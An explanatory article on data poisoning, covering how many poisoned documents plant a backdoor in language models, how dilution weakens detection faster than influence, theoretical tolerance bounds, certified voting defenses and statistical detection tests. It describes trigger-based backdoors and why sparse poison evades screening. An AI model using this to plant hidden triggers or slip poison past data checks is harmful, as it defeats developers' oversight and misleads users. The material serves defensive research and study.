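# How small a share of harmful content can influence a learning system, and how detection changes as that share shrinks

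## What dilution means and how it is measured

In research on harmful content, dilution means mixing a small amount of harmful material into a much larger amount of benign material. The harmful part may be a handful of tampered documents in the data a computer model learns from, an abusive passage in a long text, or an occasional forbidden post on a social media platform. Researchers want to know how much influence the harmful part keeps as the amount of benign material grows, and how hard it becomes to detect. In machine learning, harmful material can become harder to detect faster than it loses influence. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted the same hidden behavior in language models of very different sizes using 250 documents per model, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much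 clean text as the smallest.

### Training sets, documents and platforms

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from an enormous collection of examples, called its training set. Developers gather much of the training set from the public web, which outsiders can edit. A poisoned example is one that somebody has added or altered to change what the model learns. Training on poisoned and clean examples adjusts the same internal numbers, called parameters, so clean data can in principle counteract poison.

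Harmful content can also be diluted within a single document, where a moderator or moderation program has to find the harmful sentences and no model is being trained on the text. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, built such documents by adding harmless sentences to a fixed number of harmful ones. They fixed the number instead of the ratio because a ratio depends on both the amount of harmful text and the total length, so it doesn't show which of the two caused a change in the result.

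On a platform the usual unit is the view. Facebook (2019) compared its measure to the concentration of a pollutant in air: of all the times people see any content, how often do they see content that breaks the rules? Google's *Transparency Report* gives a similar figure for YouTube, the violative view rate, which reviewers estimate from a sample of views. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, write out the formula that Pinterest uses. If item j received C_j views on a given day, and Y_j is 1 when the item breaks a policy and 0 when it does not, then

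prevalence = Σ C_j Y_j / Σ C_j

If a platform hosts 1,000 posts and one breaks the rules, the harmful share by posts is 0.1%. If that post draws 2,000 of the day's 100,000 views, prevalence by views is 2%. If moderators remove it before anyone opens it, prevalence by views is zero. Other writers use "prevalence" for the share of harmful items, so every figure needs a label showing whether it is a share of views or of items. Extra benign views lower the percentage without reducing the harm to the person who saw the bad post, which is a reason for caution in applying conclusions about platforms to training sets.

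### Backdoors

Much of the research on poisoned training data concerns backdoors, which are learned behaviors that appear only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. For classifiers, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines backdoor poisoning as an attack that causes a model to misclassify inputs containing the trigger.

In some of their experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a harmless behavior in a model. The model continues English text in English unless a certain phrase, called the trigger, has appeared, in which case it switches to German. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the planted behavior appears, so a model that switches on 90 of 100 such inputs has an attack success rate of 90%.

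That number is not enough to establish a backdoor, because a model that wrote everything in German would score 100%. Souly and colleagues therefore also measured how often the model stayed in English without the trigger, and how often it did so after a phrase that resembled the trigger. A backdoor that scores high on all three measures is very hard to find by ordinary testing, because testers who do not know the phrase have no reason to type it.

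### Counts, shares and the choice of unit

The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned examples in a training set. The poison share divides the poisoned examples, or the text in them, by the whole set. Converting one into the other takes only the average length of a document. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged about 1,680 tokens:

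250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

An attack of 420,000 tokens makes up about 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the study's largest model, which has 13 billion parameters. The same 420,000 tokens make up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train a model with 600 million parameters. These shares differ by a factor of about 22, so someone who reads only the percentages would conclude that the larger model had faced a much weaker attack, even though the number of tokens was the same.

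A share of documents also differs from a share of tokens, because documents vary in length. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a family of open language models, describes a pool of 9.97 billion documents and 9.31 trillion tokens, or about 930 tokens per document. Scientific PDFs make up roughly 1% of the documents but 10% of the tokens. At 930 tokens per document, a corpus of 260 billion tokens would hold about 280 million documents, and 250 poisoned ones would be 0.00009% of them. That is little more than half their share of the tokens, because the poisoned documents are longer than average.

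The share of harmful content also depends on the stage at which it is counted. The developers of Olmo 3 repeated some sources and thinned out others before training. Their collection of mathematical web pages made up under 0.4% of the tokens in the pool but 2.56% of those in the final mix. The model would have trained on a poisoned page in that collection more than four times on average, but might not have trained at all on a page from a thinned-out source.

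Whether the count or the share predicts the damage depends on what the poison does. The backdoors of Souly and colleagues followed the count. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured something else, the general quality of a model on clean text. Their yardstick was perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the training text was corrupt, and found that the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law in the poison share ε:

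Δ ≈ C ε^a

Here C and a are constants fitted to the data, and both vary with model size and training time. Under such a law, a fixed number of poisoned documents does less damage as the corpus grows. This is consistent with the backdoor result, because general quality depends on the whole training set, whereas very little clean text contains the trigger and can teach the model how to respond to it.

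Some cases are not described by either the count or the share of poisoned examples. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a user named Michael wrote to it. The examples had no effect on their own. After the researchers mixed in 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time, even though the poison count was unchanged and the poison share had dropped to under 5%. The clean examples added contrast by showing the model the same task without the name.

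### Enough to influence and enough to notice

Defending a training set involves two thresholds, which need not be the same: the smallest amount of poison that changes the model and the smallest amount that a given check can detect. NIST describes a trade-off for attackers. Cleaning a dataset works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of it, so adding more poison strengthens the effect but also raises the risk of discovery. This trade-off is much weaker if the effect depends on the number of poisoned documents while discovery depends on their share. Each clean document added to the corpus then lowers the risk of discovery without changing the effect, so the range of amounts that work undetected widens as corpora grow.

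Detecting that a collection contains harmful content is also a different task from identifying which items are harmful. Pinterest's daily sample yields an estimate of how much violating content people saw, but it identifies only the violating posts that fall into the sample. Ghorbanpour and Fraser found a similar gap within single texts. They gave language models a numbered list of sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. As the number of harmless sentences grew, the models still listed about the right number of sentences, but they wrongly listed more harmless ones and missed more harmful ones. The researchers suggest that a long list lets a model estimate roughly how many harmful sentences to expect but doesn't provide enough evidence to identify them.

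Sometimes it is enough to know that a dataset contains poison. A developer who bought the dataset can return it, but one who collected the data from the web has to find the poisoned items.

### Checks on documents, collections and models

A document-level defense evaluates each item separately, as a toxicity filter does when it scores individual web pages. If the filter's cutoff is fixed, it classifies a page the same way whether the corpus has a thousand pages or a billion. Dilution's only effect on such a filter is to add benign pages that it may wrongly flag. However, the filter works only if the item carries some sign of harm. In the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, every poisoned training item was a request for numbers followed by a list of integers, and none contained any German.

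A corpus-level defense uses statistics or comparisons across many items. A common version clusters training examples by the model's internal representations of them and looks for a cluster that differs from the rest. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GradSentry* that clustering needs enough examples to form reliable groups, and can fail when poisoned examples are too sparse to stand out or so numerous that they become the majority. Their method computes how training on each example would adjust one part of the model, then measures how evenly that adjustment is spread over different directions. The adjustments from poisoned examples tended to be spread more evenly.

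The method scores each example without comparing it to others, but it sets the cutoff using the distribution of scores over the whole dataset. If the scores do not form two clear groups, it uses a fixed value instead. A single method can therefore involve both judging individual documents and examining the collection.

A model-level defense tests the trained model instead of its data. One approach searches for an input pattern that reliably sets off a suspicious response, to try to reconstruct the trigger. Another trains a second program to tell poisoned models from clean ones, which can require training thousands of models for comparison. These tests do not have to find 250 documents among millions, so a larger corpus does not by itself make them harder. However, they can only be run after the developer has paid for training, and NIST notes that they generally assume a fixed trigger pattern.

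Zhao and colleagues instead group document-level and corpus-level checks as "data-level" methods and add a class for methods that screen inputs while the model is in use. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts defenses by whether they act before, during or after training.

### Precision when harm is rare

Two rates describe how well a detector separates harmful items from benign ones. Recall, r, is the share of harmful items that it flags, and the false positive rate, f, is the share of benign items that it flags. Someone who has to act on the flags needs a third quantity, precision, which is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Precision depends on the prevalence p, here the share of items that are harmful:

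precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

The numerator is the fraction of all items that are harmful and flagged. The denominator adds the fraction that are benign and flagged.

If a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 bad ones, a detector with 99% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags about 248 of the bad documents and about a million good ones. Its precision is therefore about 0.025%, or one correct flag in roughly 4,000. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in four million. The 99% recall is a generous assumption for a kind of poison nobody has seen before.

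The effect is clear even when harmful content is much less rare. Ghorbanpour and Fraser had Meta's LLaMA-3 model judge online comments one at a time, both in an original dataset where about 11% of comments were toxic and in a balanced version with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments. The model caught 98% of the toxic comments in each, and its false positive rate, calculated from their figures, was about 30% in each. Precision, however, was 76% in the balanced version and 28% in the original.

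How much a million false alarms matter depends on what happens after something is flagged. A developer who deletes every flagged document loses 0.1% of the corpus and leaves only two or three of the 250 bad documents, which seems worthwhile. If people have to read each flagged document, the same detector is close to useless. On a platform, a false alarm can take down somebody's legitimate post. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at under 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that users produce in a quarter, which could still mean well over a hundred million mistakes. The same page also gives the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook as 0.15% to 0.16%, but that is a share of views, so it cannot be combined in the formula with a rate per item.

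Poor precision might seem to leave open an easier route to noticing, if not finding, the contamination: adding up the flags. This is a simple form of pooling, the combining of weak evidence from many items into one decision. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction that recovers prevalence from the share of items flagged:

p = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

In the example, a clean corpus would produce 1,000,000 flags on average, and the contaminated one about 1,000,247. With exact inputs, the correction gives a harmful share of 250 in a billion. But if the true false positive rate were 0.100025% instead of 0.1%, a clean corpus would produce about as many flags as the contaminated one. Even to reduce the standard error of the measured rate to that difference of 0.000025 percentage points, a developer would need about 16 billion documents already known to be clean.

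## Theory: how much contamination a learner can tolerate

The effect of poisoned examples that escape detection depends on the learner, the procedure that turns a training set into a model. Theorists have studied for decades how much contamination a learner can tolerate, mostly for classifiers, which assign each input to one of several classes. They usually state this limit as a share of the training set, which seems to conflict with the experiments in which the same number of poisoned documents worked on language models of very different sizes.

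### The malicious-noise bound

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, considered a learner that receives labeled examples one by one. Each time, with probability q, an adversary may replace the example with anything at all. The adversary has unlimited computing power, knows the rule that the learner is trying to find, and can see the learner's internal state. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error rate below e if

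q ≥ e / (1 + e)

For 99% accuracy, e is 0.01 and the limit is about 0.0099. Once about 0.99% of the examples are corrupt, no learner can guarantee 99% accuracy, however many examples it receives and however long it computes.

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, proves this with two inputs, u and v. Suppose u makes up 99% of the clean data and v the other 1%, and the two possible rules agree on u but disagree on v. On every turn it gets, the adversary gives the learner v with the wrong label. At the limit, about 100 out of 10,100 examples are corrupt. The 10,000 honest examples include 100 copies of v, so the learner sees v 100 times with the right label and 100 times with the wrong one. It would see the same data if the other rule were true, so it can only guess, and a wrong guess misclassifies the 1% of clean data that is v.

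The attack needs little corruption because all of it goes into one rare input. Random mistakes do much less harm. If chance alone flips the labels, a learner with enough data can tolerate any rate below one half, because the right label stays in the majority for every input. Diochnos also distinguishes noise, where chance decides which examples the adversary may change, from poisoning, where the adversary has a fixed budget and picks the targets. Kearns and Li remark that their results extend to an adversary who may change a fixed fraction of the sample in any way, which is closer to poisoning.

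A learner can get fairly close to the limit. Kearns and Li showed that when q is below e/4, any rule that agrees with nearly all of a large enough sample will very probably have an error rate below e on clean data, although finding such a rule may take an exhaustive search. Getting closer takes more data. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a learner needs at least on the order of e/Δ² examples, plus a term for the complexity of the task, where Δ is the limit minus q. For e = 0.01, and ignoring constant factors, e/Δ² is about 400 when q is half the limit and about a million when q is 0.0001 below it.

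*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives the limit as 2e/(1 + 2e), which for small e is nearly twice as high but still roughly proportional to e. More importantly, the bound covers the worst case over all possible data. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024) notes that it applies when the distribution of inputs is unrestricted. For classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary, that paper obtains a tolerable noise rate that does not shrink with e. This is possible only for data that rule out constructions like the one with u and v.

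### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Tolerance also depends on how much clean data a task requires. Kearns and Li showed how to convert a learner that needs s clean examples into one that tolerates a corrupted share on the order of ln(s)/s. The converted learner trains many times on small fresh samples, then keeps the result that best fits some further examples. If s is 1,000 and 0.69% of examples are corrupt, a sample of 1,000 contains about seven corrupt examples on average. Roughly one sample in a thousand contains none, and the learner needs only one such sample to succeed.

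Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a general limit of this kind. Suppose the most data-efficient learner for a task needs n clean examples to make an accurate prediction. The conjecture is that no learner with a training set of N examples can tolerate more than about

N / n

poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If n is 1,000, a training set of 100,000 could tolerate on the order of 100 poisoned examples, and a training set of 10 million on the order of 10,000. The tolerable count grows with the dataset while the tolerable share stays at about 1/n.

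Wang and colleagues state the formal version for one test input at a time because some inputs are harder to learn than others. A handwritten 1 is usually easier than an 8, so it should also take more poison to disrupt. For a given input, n is the smallest number of random clean examples that lets some learner predict the input's most likely label with at least a fixed probability. The conjecture is that, for every learner, there is an attack that changes on average at most a constant times N/n examples and reduces the chance of a right answer to that of a random guess. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can both insert and remove examples.

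The simplest example is a task that matches inputs to labels one to one. Each training example shows a randomly chosen input with its label, so a learner knows little about a given input until it appears. With 100 inputs, a learner needs 69 examples for an even chance of seeing that input at least once, and the number needed is proportional to the number of inputs.

In a training set of 100,000 examples, each of the 100 inputs appears about 1,000 times. An attacker can swap the labels of A and another input, B, throughout the set with about 2,000 relabelings, or 2% of the examples. The poisoned set is as consistent as the clean one, and a learner that takes its associations from the data will learn the swapped labels. With 1,000 inputs instead of 100, the learner needs ten times as many clean examples, and the attacker needs a tenth as many changes in a set of the same size. The argument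 assumes that the learner treats labels interchangeably, which excludes a program that gives the same answer whatever the data.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for this task and two others. In one, every input has an unrelated label, so a learner can only memorize. In the other, each class is a round Gaussian cloud of points, and a prediction becomes harder to learn and easier to disrupt as the test input's distances to two class centers become more equal. They did not prove the conjecture for tasks in general.

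They also offer a broader argument for why problems that require more data should be more vulnerable to contamination. Let δ be the total variation distance between two possible data distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Telling the distributions apart with reasonable confidence takes at least on the order of 1/δ examples. An attacker can make a sample of N examples from one look like a sample from the other by changing δN of them on average. If δ is 0.01, a learner needs at least on the order of 100 examples, and the attacker has to change an average of 1% of the training set. The two rules in the proof of the malicious-noise bound are an example, since they differ on only 1% of the data.

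### Voting across separate parts of the data

The conjecture puts an upper limit on how much poison a learner can tolerate, but showing that a learner can survive some smaller amount requires a method with a guarantee. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k separate parts, trains one model on each part, and has the models vote. A hash function assigns each example to a part by computing a number from the example's content. Adding or removing one example therefore changes only one part and at most one vote.

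Suppose 1,200 models vote on an image of a digit. 1,000 vote for "1", 100 vote for "7", and the rest are scattered. Each vote that the attacker controls can narrow the gap of 900 by at most two, by moving from "1" to "7". Ties go to the lower digit, so the answer stays "1" after any 450 insertions or removals. In general,

tolerated changes = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. Even a unanimous vote tolerates at most k/2 changes.

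This method leaves the poison in place and limits how many votes it can affect. It does not judge documents, search the collection for anomalies or test the finished model, so its guarantee covers every kind of poison, including kinds that nobody has thought of yet.

Levine and Feizi tested it on three standard image collections. The fourth column below gives the number of insertions or removals at which half the test images were still both correctly classified and covered by the guarantee.

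| Images | Training set | Parts | Guaranteed changes | Accuracy without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.20% |
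| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 39,209 | 100 | 4 | 55.90% |

With 1,200 parts, the guarantee for digits covers 0.75% of the training set. The best guarantee for photographs covers nine images, or 0.018%. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, so the guarantees cover only half as many altered images (224 digits or four photographs).

The difference comes from how much data each model needs. A digit classifier trained on 50 images was right 77% of the time, compared with 56% for a photograph classifier trained on 1,000. Splitting the photographs into 250 parts raised the maximum guarantee from 25 changes to 125, but the individual models became so inaccurate that they agreed less often, and the actual guarantee shrank.

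This fits the conjecture. If n examples are enough for a reasonably accurate model, a developer can split the data into N/n parts, and the vote can withstand a number of changes proportional to N/n. If the conjecture is true, no defense can beat this by more than a constant factor, and the way to tolerate more poison is to make models accurate with fewer examples. Wang and colleagues tried this by training on automatically varied copies of the images. On CIFAR-10, models reached similar accuracy with half the data, and the guaranteed number of changes roughly doubled. On traffic signs, they needed only a quarter to a third of the data, and the guaranteed number more than tripled. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantees in another way, by reusing each example in several models.

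Voting reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) applied it to ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, at reduced resolution. A single model had an accuracy of 52.53%. Voting among three models lowered this to 35.92%. Voting among 16 lowered it to 18.29% and provided a guarantee against at most eight changes.

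### Why backdoors can follow a count

Under the conjecture, the number of poisoned documents a learner can tolerate grows with the training set, whereas Souly and colleagues found that about the same number was enough to poison a model at every size they tried. The two are compatible because N/n is an upper bound on what the best possible defense can tolerate, and a single model trained on the whole corpus may tolerate far less. In principle, a developer could divide the corpus into more parts as it grows, and 250 poisoned documents would still affect no more than 250 votes. But if a language model needs most of its corpus to reach the desired quality, n is close to N and the corpus can't be divided into even two parts that are each large enough.

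Another explanation is that the trigger is rare in clean text, though this is an informal argument, not a theorem. In the argument with u and v, the attacker has to match the number of honest copies of v. If v is 1% of all inputs, that number grows in proportion to the corpus, so the attacker needs a fixed share. If v is instead an input with a backdoor trigger, the clean corpus may contain no copies of it, and a larger corpus then adds none for the attacker to match. A bound on the average error rate doesn't protect against this attack either, because inputs that almost never occur contribute almost nothing to the average.

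This explanation should stop working when the trigger phrase is common enough in clean text. The largest corpus that Souly and colleagues used would hold about 280 million documents of average length. If a phrase occurs naturally in one document per billion, the clean text in that corpus probably doesn't contain it, and 250 poisoned documents supply practically every example. If it occurs in one per million, the corpus contains about 280 clean examples, which outnumber the poisoned ones. A corpus of 13 million documents, about the size for their smallest model, would contain only 13 clean examples. For a trigger that common, the number of poisoned documents needed should rise with the size of the corpus.

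Wang and Feizi's experiments bear indirectly on this explanation. They planted a backdoor by adding a black patch to some training images and relabeling them as a target class. With a one-pixel patch and 1,281 poisoned images, 0.1% of the training set, a single model assigned 67.36% of the patched test images to the target class. Wang and Feizi then divided the same data among 16 models, each of which received about 80 poisoned images out of 80,000. The attack now succeeded on only 0.35% of the test images, and the poison share alone cannot explain that drop because it was still 0.1%.

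The count alone does not explain their results either. With a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, 32 poisoned images in the full training set gave an attack success rate of 70.27%. When 128 poisoned images were spread over 16 models, each model had only about eight, a quarter as many, but they made up four times the share of its training data. The models' vote went to the target class 83.50% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the 16 models were also smaller and less accurate, and a vote can exaggerate whatever most of the models do.

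The lack of opposing examples doesn't explain why a backdoor takes 250 documents and not five, or why clean training on the same parameters doesn't gradually erase it. It also doesn't explain the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, in which clean examples without the trigger made the backdoor work.

### How strong a trigger has to be

An attacker with less poison may be able to compensate with a more conspicuous trigger. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) worked out this tradeoff for a model simple enough to solve exactly. The clean data form two Gaussian clouds, one for each class. The attacker takes a share of one class, shifts those examples some distance in a fixed direction, and gives them the other class's label. The shift is the trigger, and the distance is its strength. At test time, the attacker applies the same shift to clean inputs. The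 poison share is measured within one class, so it is twice the share of the whole training set.

Seddik and Seddik compared a linear classifier, which gives each part of the input a fixed weight, with a model that adds the square of one feature. A feature is a weighted combination of the parts of the input. In the second model the feature adapts to the data, which is called feature learning and is a large part of what modern neural networks do. For a given attack success rate, the required strength follows

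strength ∝ share^(−1/2) without feature learning

strength ∝ share^(−1/4) with feature learning

With one-hundredth as much poison, the attacker needs a trigger 10 times as strong in the linear model but only about 3.2 times as strong in the other model.

The exponents come from how each model responds to the trigger. In the linear classifier, the poisoned examples shift the weights in the trigger's direction by an amount proportional to share × strength. Adding the trigger to a test input moves the input in the same direction by an amount equal to the strength, so the push toward the wrong class is proportional to share × strength². With feature learning, the model learns a feature aligned with the trigger and gives the square of that feature a weight proportional to share × strength². The trigger also makes the squared feature proportional to strength², so the push is proportional to share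 × strength⁴. To keep the push constant as the share falls, the attacker has to raise the strength in inverse proportion to the square root of the share for the linear classifier, and to its fourth root with feature learning.

Accuracy on clean inputs barely changes in either case, since the effect is proportional to the square of the share. The attack's success rate also has a ceiling, however strong the trigger. When the classes are far enough apart for 93% clean accuracy, the formula gives a ceiling of about 98.5% for very small shares. Feature learning lets the attacker reach the same ceiling with a weaker trigger.

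Seddik and Seddik checked the laws on simulated data, some of it with the same averages and variation as real images. For handwritten 3s and 8s, with 1% of one class poisoned and a trigger strength of 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without. They also trained a neural network with its features either frozen or free to adapt. The adaptive version needed a weaker trigger at every poisoned share they tried.

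The theory assumes Gaussian data, unlimited training examples and a feature that points exactly along the best direction for detecting the trigger. The last assumption is close to accurate, as features trained by gradient descent, the usual method, reached 60% to 95% of the maximum alignment. The assumption of unlimited data matters more. With infinitely many examples, poison can only be measured as a share, so the theory alone cannot show that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough. Seddik and Seddik present their result as a mechanism for the finding of Souly and colleagues, but their law implies that if the number of poisoned documents stays fixed while the corpus grows 22-fold, the trigger has to become about 2.2 times stronger, or 4.7 times without feature learning. Souly and colleagues did not need a stronger trigger for their larger models. The theory therefore explains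 why dilution might hinder an attacker only a little, but not why it would have no effect. The simulations by Seddik and Seddik also used shares between 1% and 36% of a class, thousands of times higher than the shares in language model experiments.

Strengthening the trigger in the training data can make an attack less effective. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, varied the strength of the training trigger while keeping the test-time trigger fixed. This matches attacks in which the attacker can edit training images freely but at test time has to use something like a small sticker on a real road sign. As the training trigger became stronger, the attack success rate rose to a peak and then declined, while accuracy on clean inputs improved. Examples with a very strong trigger are easy to classify, so the model needs only a slight adjustment toward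 the trigger to get them right, which is too small for the weaker test-time trigger to work.

For one common training objective, the squared error, they derived a formula for how far the model's weights align with the trigger. If α is the strength of the training trigger, then

alignment ≈ Aα / (B + Cα²)

where A, B and C depend on the data and the poison share. The peak is at α = √(B/C). When the share is small, A and C are roughly proportional to it. Reducing the poison 100-fold therefore moves the peak to a training trigger 10 times stronger and makes the peak 10 times lower. In this model an attacker who cannot strengthen the test trigger cannot fully make up for dilution.

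This is compatible with the laws of Seddik and Seddik, in which the test trigger grows with the training trigger. Multiplying the alignment by α gives Aα²/(B + Cα²), which rises with α toward a ceiling. For small shares, this expression depends on share × α², as in their linear case.

Flynn and colleagues also found that the most effective trigger lies along the direction in which the clean data vary least, because the classifier has little signal there to counteract it. Seddik and Seddik's formula implies the same, although their text states the opposite. As in the argument about missing clean examples, the attacker does best where clean data provide the least information.

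The proofs of Flynn and colleagues apply to linear classifiers trained on Gaussian data with about as many dimensions as examples, and to triggers unrelated to the difference between the classes. The same patterns appeared when they trained ResNet-18, a standard image recognition network, on two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs. They poisoned 5% of that training set, so the experiment does not show whether a stronger trigger would also backfire when poison is very rare.

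## Theory: how detection weakens as the harmful share falls

Enough poisoned documents to change a model can still be too few to notice in the training data. In the earlier example, 250 bad documents in a billion added only about 247 flags to a million false alarms. Even a developer who knew the exact false positive rate would miss this increase, because the count typically varies by about 1,000 in either direction by chance.

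If a detector gives each document a score instead of only a yes or no, the developer can pick any cutoff and compare the number of documents above it with the number expected from a clean corpus. Statisticians have worked out how the success of such comparisons depends on the size of the corpus, the number of harmful documents in it, and how suspicious a typical harmful document looks by itself.

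### Rare and weak signals

Suppose a check gives every item a score, scaled so that benign items have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. In a clean collection, all n scores come from one distribution, F. If a share ε of the items is bad, the scores come from a mixture

(1 − ε)F + εG

where G is the distribution of scores among bad items. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, took F to be a bell curve and G to be the same curve shifted upward by an amount μ. They expressed both the share and the shift in terms of n:

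ε = n^(−β)

μ = √(2r ln n)

The exponent β measures how rare bad items are. There are n^(1−β) of them, so β = 1/2 means √n bad items, and β near 1 means only a handful. The number r measures their strength on a scale set by the highest of n benign scores, which is roughly √(2 ln n). When r is below 1, a typical bad item scores lower than the most suspicious benign one.

### The detection boundary

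For each degree of rarity there is a minimum strength at which detection becomes possible:

r = β − 1/2, if 1/2 < β ≤ 3/4

r = (1 − √(1 − β))², if 3/4 < β < 1

When r is above this boundary, the best test's probabilities of a false alarm and of a miss both approach zero as n grows. Below it, the two probabilities add up to nearly 1 for every test, which is no better than ignoring the data. The mathematician Yuri Ingster proved this first. Donoho and Jin introduced a simple test that works whenever r is above the boundary and doesn't require β or r as inputs.

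The formulas come from looking for the most informative cutoff. Put the cutoff at √(2q ln n) and ignore factors that change slowly with n. About n^(1−q) benign scores exceed it, and chance moves that number by about the square root, n^((1−q)/2). The number of bad scores above the cutoff is about n^(1−β−(√q−√r)²). Dividing the bad scores by the chance variation gives n raised to the power

(1 + q)/2 − β − (√q − √r)²

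Detection works if some q makes this exponent positive. The exponent is largest at q = 4r, where it equals r − (β − 1/2), and setting that value to zero gives the first formula. Setting q = 4r puts the cutoff at twice the typical bad score. Only a small fraction of the bad items score that high, but the number of benign items falls even faster as the cutoff rises. Once r exceeds 1/4, twice the typical bad score is above almost every benign score. Raising the cutoff that far only loses bad items, so the best choice is q = 1, which gives the second formula.

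### Higher criticism

Nobody knows the best cutoff in advance, because it depends on how suspicious the bad items look, so Donoho and Jin tried them all. They built on an idea of the statistician John Tukey, who told his students about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed a second-level test, which he called higher criticism, of whether the number of significant results is surprising. The psychologist's count is 0.43 standard deviations below the number expected by chance, so it is no evidence of a real effect.

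The general version has four steps:

1. Convert each score into a p-value, the probability that a benign item would score at least as high.
2. Sort the p-values from the smallest, p(1), to the largest, p(n).
3. For each position i, compute √n × (i/n − p(i)) / √(p(i)(1 − p(i))).
4. Take the largest of these values, usually over the smaller half of the p-values, and compare it with a level that clean data rarely exceed.

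In the third step, i/n is the fraction of items with a p-value of p(i) or less, and p(i) is the fraction expected if every item is benign. The formula gives the excess of the first fraction over the second in standard deviations.

Trying many cutoffs creates more opportunities for a false alarm, so the final comparison has to be stricter than for a single test, though the adjustment is small. In their later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, Donoho and Jin (2015) simulated clean data and found that a level of about 3.2 to 3.3 keeps false alarms at 5%, whether there are 1,000 items or 125,000. This version of the test skips p-values below 1/n. Without that change, one extremely high benign score can dominate the result, and keeping false alarms at 0.1% would require a level of about 30 instead of 5.

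One of their simulations used a million scores, of which 1,000 came from a distribution shifted up by about two standard deviations. Higher criticism separated the contaminated collections well from the clean ones, although individual bad items were hard to tell from benign ones. Above a score of 2.04, the typical value for a bad item, there are about 500 bad scores and 20,700 benign ones. Above 4.08, there are about 21 bad scores and 22 benign ones. A clean collection would have only about 22 scores that high, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the 21 extra scores are an excess of more than four standard deviations. A person who inspected the items above 4.08 would find that about half were harmless, and would miss 98% of the bad ones.

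### Knowing that bad items exist and knowing which they are

Picking out the bad items requires a stronger signal. To catch most of them, the cutoff has to be below their typical score, so q must be less than r. For most of the flagged items to be bad, the n^(1−q) benign scores above the cutoff have to be fewer than the n^(1−β) bad items, so q must be greater than β. Both conditions can hold only if r is greater than β. The boundary for identifying items is therefore

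r = β

compared with β − 1/2 for detecting that some exist, when β is at most 3/4.

For 250 bad documents in a billion, β is about 0.73. The detection boundary corresponds to a shift of about 3.1 standard deviations, and the identification boundary to about 5.5. The table gives the same calculation for other collections and includes a column for a simpler test that uses only the highest score. That test's boundary is (1 − √(1 − β))² however rare the bad documents are.

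| Items | Bad items | Shift to detect, all cutoffs | Shift to detect, highest score only | Shift to identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 250 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 1 billion | 250 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| 1 trillion | 250 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 4.8 |

In the first three rows, the number of bad documents stays fixed while benign ones are added. As the corpus grows a millionfold, the evidence needed from each bad document rises by a factor of about 2.5 for detection and 1.6 for identification. Dilution can therefore defeat a check on which bad documents stand out only slightly, but not one on which they stand out strongly.

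Combining many scores with higher criticism beats looking at the single most suspicious item only when β is below 3/4, which means there are more than roughly n^(1/4) bad items, or about 178 in a billion documents. With 250 bad documents, higher criticism and the highest score have practically the same detection boundary, but with 10,000 the difference is substantial. Other ways of combining scores do worse. Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of all the p-values, and Donoho and Jin proved that it fails whenever β is above 1/2 and the shift is no more than √(2 ln n), because the ordinary variation of all the benign items hides the few bad ones.

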